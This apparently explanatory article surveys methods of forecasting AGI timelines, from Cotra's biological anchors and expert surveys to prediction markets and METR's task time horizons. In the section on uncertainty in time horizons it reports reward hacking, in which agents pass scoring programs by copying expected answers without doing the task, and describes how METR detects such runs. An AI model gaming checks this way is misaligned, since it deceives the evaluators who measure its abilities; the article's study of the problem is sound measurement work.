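The medians cover 13 orders of magnitude. For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020.

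**Algorithmic progress.** Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation. Forecasters combine this with hardware growth by measuring effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms. If a new method needs half as many operations to reach the same result, the same computers provide twice as much effective compute. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the forecast.

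Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

**Willingness to spend.** Spending on the largest training run would grow rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

At their post-2025 rates, these three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. Effective compute would then take 28 years, until 2048, to grow from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴. Cotra's full model, which included the faster early growth, the later limits and all the anchors, gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

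Other reasonable inputs moved the estimated arrival date by decades. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the chance of arrival by 2036 was 18% with Cotra's best guesses, 2% with conservative inputs and 45% with aggressive ones. The conservative inputs gave a median of 2090.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence in training over short horizons and surprisingly fast progress.

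That year, Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced some of the model's inputs with superforecasters' predictions but kept Cotra's estimate of the compute needed. This instead lowered the estimated chance of arrival by 2050 to about 20%.

### Arguments over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the comparison with biology altogether. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, paraphrases him as expecting someone to publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away when it is really two years away. Defenders reply that Cotra's method would have given about 2050 in earlier years as well, so its date does not keep receding. Yudkowsky also objected that a new method might not need anything like the brain's computation, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

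Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra didn't make about how developers will build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the anchors are useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. If evolution produced intelligence by a wasteful search, engineers should need no more computation than evolution did.

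Cotra had some evidence for that upper limit. Training AlphaStar, an AI that plays *StarCraft II*, took less computation than Cotra estimates evolution used in one second, yet it produced abilities far beyond those of the earliest jellyfish-like animals. But Lin, in a prize-winning review, points out that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains an AGI and that a computer can search efficiently. Without such a set, even as much computation as evolution used in total might not be enough. Cotra allows for this by putting 10% weight on "more than any anchor", although Lin's objection could justify a larger weight.

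Another complaint is that the anchors and their weights are arbitrary. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answers in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. This is reassuring about the median, but it is little evidence that the extreme anchors are sound, and Alexander accepts that the result may have been luck.

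The anchors also matter less if effective compute grows faster. The lowest and highest medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes 33 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and 13 years if it grows by a factor of ten.

The objection to treating compute as the only input is strongest for near-term forecasts. A developer that can afford a training run may still lack data, need time for testing or have to wait for regulators. Cotra accepted this and expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, but to underestimate it for the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found a different route by then. Epoch AI defends the simplification by noting that many successful AI methods were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute.

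### The inputs that proved wrong

In 2025, John Crox compared newer data from Epoch AI with the inputs to Cotra's forecast and to Davidson's 2023 model, which added AI that speeds up research. Alexander reports that both forecasters were fairly close on spending and the price of computation but ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was to assume that algorithmic progress made training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3 times.

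Overall, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, whereas they had expected 3.6 times. The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, presumably because it reflects the faster spending growth Cotra expected before 2025. On these figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10.7 times a year, the medium-horizon example takes about 11 years instead of 28 and ends around 2031. Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model gives 2030.

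Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classification, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Later research found that measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten between tasks, with faster progress on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. This is a lasting problem with effective compute, because the adjustment for better algorithms depends on the task used to measure it.

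Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least attention. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noted this at the time, but mainly to argue that the forecast depended on computer chips continuing to improve. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research later made the more useful criticism that Cotra had entered single values for algorithmic progress and prices where ranges were needed, which made the model too confident. Using ranges and testing which inputs mattered most could have exposed the problem in 2020.

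Alexander concludes that the headline date was about 20 years too late, but this has not been settled because AGI has not arrived. So far, the corrected date of 2030 agrees only with other people's current forecasts. Cotra's milestone could also come well after AGI, since Cotra associated it with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky was right about new methods. Around 2024, developers began to improve results by having models do much more computation while answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm, but a forecast based only on training compute leaves out this way of improving capability.

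The faster growth also affects Davidson's base rate. Crox estimates that raw compute, before any adjustment for algorithms, grows 3.6 times a year. If the largest training runs have grown that fast since 2020, they have already reached the size that Davidson's cautious case gave for 2036. Measured by compute, 16 years' worth of trials would then have failed in about six years. Those failures lower the chance that each new trial succeeds, but new trials are also arriving faster. Anyone using that version now needs to recalculate the 15%.

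Sarma and colleagues consider the trend in compute one of the better inputs to an AGI forecast because it follows from the economics of hardware, though they want independent researchers to test the models built on it. The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute in its 2026 model, but it estimates the amount needed from the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, without comparison to the brain.

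## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

A forecaster can also ask people who may know more about AI and combine their answers into one distribution. The choice of people, the wording of the question and the method of combining answers can each move the resulting date by years.

How forecasts are combined affects the result even when everyone answers the same question. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013. Four groups of researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late dates pulled the mean decades later. A date of 4000 affects the median no more than a date of 2060 does. The mean also leaves out anyone who answered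 "never", because they gave no date.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites every author it can contact who recently published at certain leading venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more venues and invited about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on AI risk would have less influence on whether they took part. Respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

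| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The December 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' 2026 report on it, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". These were the newest survey answers, but they were two years old by the end of 2026.

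Each respondent gives only three dates, or three probabilities, for HLMI, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers to estimate the rest. This gives a smooth curve, defined by two parameters, that rises from zero and approaches 100% in the distant future. They then average everyone's curves for each year. The survey's headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

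For example, suppose three researchers expect a 50% chance of HLMI after 10, 20 and 120 years, and each thinks the chance is the same every year. (This gives the simplest kind of gamma distribution.) After *t* years, the average probability is:

1 − (2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/20) + 2^(−*t*/120)) ÷ 3

The average curve reaches 50% after about 24 years, whereas the mean of the three researchers' dates is 50 years and the median is 20. If the most sceptical researcher changes 120 years to 1,000, the mean of the dates jumps to 343 years, but the average curve reaches 50% only four years later. Averaging the curves therefore takes account of sceptics without letting one of them decide the result.

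AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that using more flexible curves made almost no difference to the combined forecast, but using the median height of the curves each year instead of the mean made a large difference. The analyst had very little confidence that the median would be an improvement. A good reason to keep the mean is that it takes every researcher's forecast into account. In the example above, the median curve is the middle researcher's, so the other two could give almost any forecast without affecting it.

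The reanalysis more confidently recommends showing the range of individual answers, because a single line with a narrow error band is easy to misread. The 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, and their forecasts were no more alike. A larger sample gives a better estimate of what researchers think on average, but it doesn't mean they know more about when HLMI will arrive.

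### Why the date moved by 13 years

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. The second figure is based on the 2022 result as Grace (2022) first reported it, which was 2059. Over the next fourteen months, the wait fell to 24 years.

The new venues do not explain the drop. In 2023, respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the same views as the other respondents. Grace and colleagues also compared people who answered in the same format in both years and found a drop much too large to be due to chance.

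The researchers' other answers do not readily explain the drop in their HLMI dates. Both surveys asked for dates for the same 32 narrower tasks, and these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though HLMI had moved earlier. Someone with a worked-out view of how progress on tasks leads to HLMI would be unlikely to answer this way. The change probably owes more to the general impression ChatGPT made than to any calculation.

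Another result gives the 2047 date some support. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had progressed toward human-level performance during their time working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 implied by the 2047 date. This estimate ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

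### Who answers

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. With a 15% response rate, this bias could be large. If respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50% and the 85% who did not reply would have said 40%, the average across everyone surveyed would be 41.5%, and it would not reach 50% until some years after 2047.

AI Impacts has several answers to concerns about its survey's response rate. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts, as only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner, which suggests that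 the survey's date is too late. This was the only large difference in response rates that bears on the date.

AI Impacts' best check excluded everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similar stayed at 5%. This makes it less likely that people with strong opinions distorted the forecast dates, but the check did not test the dates directly.

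A high response rate would not correct for who becomes an AI researcher in the first place. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The gap between groups can be much wider. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

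People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company like Anthropic, but its staff also have more experience of what AI can do. AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, according to 59% of staff and 26% of American adults who use AI at work. An opinion survey can't separate the effect of this experience from the effect of who chooses to join, but dismissing everything employees say as bias would ignore some real knowledge.

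### What they think they are answering

The format of the question makes a large difference. In 2023, asking for probabilities in fixed years doubled the expected wait for HLMI compared with asking for dates, and it also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts uses both formats and pools the answers, which is better than using only one and hiding the difference. But the pooled date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057, and it depends on the decision to give each format to half of the respondents.

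Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are very small. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and a forecast near 50% has less room to move. The study is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the researchers' dates, though a better one to distrust the extreme ends of their distributions.

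In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents, who were mainly academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about methods and did not cover how long it would take to find whatever else is needed, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2030. Sceptics of early dates often cite the result anyway. "Current approaches" also has no fixed meaning, because one researcher may regard models that reason at length before answering as more scaling and another may regard them as a new method.

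Grace and colleagues accept that AI experts are not trained forecasters, but argue that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging works when the errors are independent, so that guesses that are too early balance those that are too late, but not if most researchers have read the same papers and share the same mistake.

### LEAP: the same people, asked again

LEAP is an attempt to do better on several of these points. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the experts and has sent them a new set of questions roughly every month since June 2025. Most of the questions will have a definite answer, so the institute can find out which panelists forecast well. Panelists also explain their answers in writing.

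When the institute introduced it, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the computer scientists and most of the economists were professors.

The institute found almost no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. Of 408 pairwise comparisons of their forecasts, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. That seems to contradict the common belief that people in the AI industry expect faster progress than economists do. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about staff there and is compatible with the large gap between Anthropic's staff and the public.

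Disagreement within each profession is much larger. The median forecast of the most optimistic quarter of experts was that AI-discovered drugs would make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040. For the least optimistic quarter, it was 10% or less. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper, about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

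The quartiles that LEAP reports for a typical expert cover only that expert's own uncertainty. If AGI dates follow the same pattern as the other questions, including disagreement among experts would double the variance and make the range about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of two).

A panel can also show whether individuals have changed their minds. The AI Impacts surveys can't do this well because different people answer each time. Panelists rated how much impact AI would have by 2040 in the first wave and again in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On the ten-level scale they used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters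 of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, so the group as a whole shifted only slightly.

In Wave 8, the experts also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it comes, they gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

In the earlier waves, the superforecasters tended to expect slower progress than the experts where the two groups differed. Superforecasters' estimates have risen considerably since 2022, when those in another tournament gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The new answers imply a chance of just over 40% by the same year, although the two questions have different rules for settling them.

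### What "if it comes" hides

The experts' 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by a given year is:

P(AGI by year *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year *t*, if it comes before 2100)

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 50% ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' estimates of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between the two puts the date at about 2057.

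The same calculation moves the early quartile only from 2039 to about 2042, but it moves the late quartile much further. A 75% chance of AGI without the condition corresponds to a 93.75% chance with it. If the conditional probability rises in a straight line from 2065 to 2100, it reaches that level around 2091. The experts gave no figures between those two years, so the late quartile could easily be ten years earlier.

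Even the 2057 date is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give it a 50%, 90% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 47.5%, 72% and 10%, and the median of those is 47.5%. The institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median to avoid this error.

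The 2047 date from AI Impacts is also conditional, because it assumes that science continues without major disruption and the fitted curves exclude "never" as an outcome. The forecasts behind the two surveys' dates of 2047 and 2050 may therefore differ by more than three years.

Wave 8 may also be out of date, because it closed six months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier, and nobody yet knows how much the panel would have changed its forecasts in response.

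### A disputed question about 2030

LEAP's most controversial question, whose results the institute later reworded, offered three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

Another objection, raised by a critic in late 2025, was that the slow scenario already described very fast progress, and that offering it as the slowest option would make the faster ones seem normal. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a good family holiday from a few prompts. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that other questions in the survey covered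 a wider range of outcomes.

The reply is logically reasonable, but the examples may still have influenced people. Some respondents had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree that much about existing AI, two of them can choose the same scenario while expecting very different amounts of progress.

Scoring the forecasts will eventually show how much these problems matter, but early results suggest that experts and superforecasters have both been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts' median forecast for a hard coding benchmark in 2026 was less than half the score a model achieved soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated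 the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had.

### Metaculus

Surveys take months or years to appear, while the forecast on Metaculus changes every day. The site takes the median of its members' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones.

Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system has been much less stable than the surveys' dates. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. (The 2026 in the headline refers to an easier question about "weakly general" AI.) By February 2026 it was July 2033, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 shows August 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters. By December 2026 the median had moved 28 months earlier, to April 2030.

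A forecast can reasonably move a lot when the news justifies it, but a good forecast should already include any change that its forecasters can see coming. When the median moves by 25 years in one year, either the news was extraordinary or the old figure deserved little confidence. Both were probably true in the year ChatGPT appeared.

Metaculus members choose which questions to answer, so the selection problem is at least as bad as in the surveys. They also have a weak incentive to get the AGI question right. A member who correctly predicts AGI in 2045 will wait 19 years for the score, and in the meantime can avoid standing out by staying near the community median.

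### Why markets misprice AGI

Betting real money gives people a stronger reason to be accurate, and the price in a market on next month's election is usually close to a probability. This works much less well for an event that may be decades away.

Two people can disagree by 50 percentage points about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2045 and still not trade on a prediction market, because they can earn interest on their money elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2045 if AGI has arrived, and traders can safely earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in 19 years is worth about 40 cents today, so someone who is 90% sure of AGI by then should pay no more than 36 cents for the contract. Someone who gives AGI only a 40% chance should pay no more than 24 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI has not arrived. The two contracts together always pay $1, so an exchange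 has to collect $1 for each pair. These two people would offer only 60 cents between them, so they would not trade.

Prediction markets can make an unlikely event look too likely because traders' money is tied up until a contract pays out. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2030, four years away, if an event has happened by then. A trader who considers the event impossible expects the opposite contract to pay $1, but at 5% annual interest that dollar is worth only about 82 cents today. The trader has no reason to pay more, so the price of the first contract can stay as high as 18 cents. An exchange can fix much of this by paying interest on the stakes.

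AGI might change what money is worth to the winner. If it makes everyone rich, an extra dollar matters less, and if it leads to a catastrophe, nobody may be left to collect. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but thinks a dollar will be worth only half as much after it arrives. At a price of *p*, a "yes" contract gains 1 − *p* if AGI arrives and loses *p* if it does not. Leaving interest aside, the trader breaks even when:

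0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 × *p*

This gives *p* = 1/3, so a trader who believes the chance is 50% will not pay more than about 33 cents. The price can also overstate the probability, because someone who expects to lose a job to AGI may buy the contract as insurance and pay more than 50 cents. To convert such a price into a probability, a forecaster would have to know what traders expect money to be worth after AGI.

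## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete

As well as collecting opinions through surveys and markets, forecasters can measure what AI agents do, plot the results against time and extend the line. The best-known trend of this kind is in the time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. METR had noticed that agents often had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together, which suggested that tasks that take people longer would be harder for agents. The time a task takes people did strongly predict whether an agent would succeed at it.

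### From tasks to a horizon

The January 2026 version of METR's test contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. METR wants every task to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

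METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and typically collects about four attempts at each. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 16, or four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

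Each agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the agent's successes and failures. If *t* is a task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is:

p(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*)))

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The number *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, the difference between them is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.

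Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and *b* is 0.6. A one-hour task is three doublings below the horizon, so the agent's chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or 86%. A 64-hour task is three doublings above it, and the chance is 14%. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

*t* = *h* × 2^(−ln 4 ÷ *b*)

Here that is about 1 hour 37 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same calculation for 99% gives less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

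The last step is to plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that estimating the horizons doesn't involve the release dates, so the method doesn't build in the exponential trend.

### What the number does not mean

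A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which of these groups a task belongs to can predict the outcome much better than someone who knows only the horizon.

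The horizon also can't be converted into a share of jobs that AI agents could do. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the project might finish the same work much faster. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

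### The trend so far

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test again in November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. At these three rates, the horizon grows about 3-fold, 7-fold and 10-fold a year.

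METR changed both the tasks and the period between the first two figures, so the figures are not clear evidence of a steady acceleration. The January revision left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. Much of that drop occurred because the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Starting the trend line in 2024 gave 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is shorter than the November figure. The fall from 4.3 to 3.6 months is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

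These are some of the horizons on the 228-task version. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
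| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

A model's estimated time horizon can differ between versions of the test. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, which was the estimate on the older tasks.

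### From a working week to a working year

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal, again citing The Information. Suppose that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a working month is about 167. The number of doublings from a week to a month is:

log₂(167 ÷ 40) = 2.06

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

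| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 24 months | 39 months |

METR plots time horizons against models' release dates, so the wait starts on the 40-hour model's release date. Counting from the date of METR's report would give a forecast that is too late.

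The starting value, "about a working week", is rounded and needs checking. If the real horizon is 20 hours, every entry in the table grows by one doubling time, and if it is 80 hours, every entry shrinks by one. As a rough check, going from the 12 hours measured earlier for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the fast rate would reach 40 hours in August 2026 and the seven-month rate in February 2027. A working week by November is therefore consistent with the fast rate and earlier than the seven-month rate implies.

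But the check is weak because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. The leading horizon grew more than sevenfold in about nine months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, but it has shrunk if the true horizon was 66 hours. A forecaster should use a range for the starting value as well as for the doubling time, and 20 to 80 hours would be a reasonable starting range here.

### Why the newest horizons are uncertain

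METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest agents. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. When an agent passes nearly every task, its curve crosses 50% at a length where there are few tasks, so one or two results can move the crossing point a long way. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

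The ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the fast rate. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still concluded in March that January's forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. METR discards failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, and accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

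None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the slope of the line stays the same. But the date for any particular horizon moves. A factor of 2.3 moves it by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast rate. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the slope. Those tasks would then look too short, and progress on them would look too slow. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

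Cheating also makes the estimates less certain. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose an agent passes a task in four of its six runs, but in two of those passes it found the expected answer and copied it. Its success rate is 67% if those two runs count as successes, 33% if they count as failures and 50% if METR leaves them out. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them. It also removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Because there are so few long tasks, these decisions can affect the time horizons of the newest agents much more than those of older ones.

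### Are all doublings equally hard?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line inside the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models. They found that difficulty rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

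This could make recent progress look faster than it was, since the line for models released since 2023 begins with GPT-4, at the bottom of the easy stretch. But growth remained fast above that stretch. The horizon grew from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 3.7 months. This compares only two models, but it suggests that the easy stretch is not the main reason for the short doubling time.

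A similar flat or steep stretch could lie above 16 hours, where there is little data. The next doublings will come easily if a one-month project takes mostly the same skills as a one-week project, but slowly if long projects require an ability that agents lack, such as learning from months of experience with the same client.

### Clean tasks and judgement

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, don't involve other people and can be marked by a program. METR's original study found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the set, and later work found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically. An agent's code might pass all its tests, for instance, but still be too badly organised to use.

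Clean tasks may affect the measured trend as well as the level, because the length of tasks that agents can complete may grow faster on work that suits how models are trained. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to a decision such as which research project to start, because the result may take months to appear and people may still disagree about it.

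METR's November update added tasks that take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored and found no use for. In the other, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

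Models still improved at the first task, designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Three grades of quality from a handful of judges can show that models improved, but they aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

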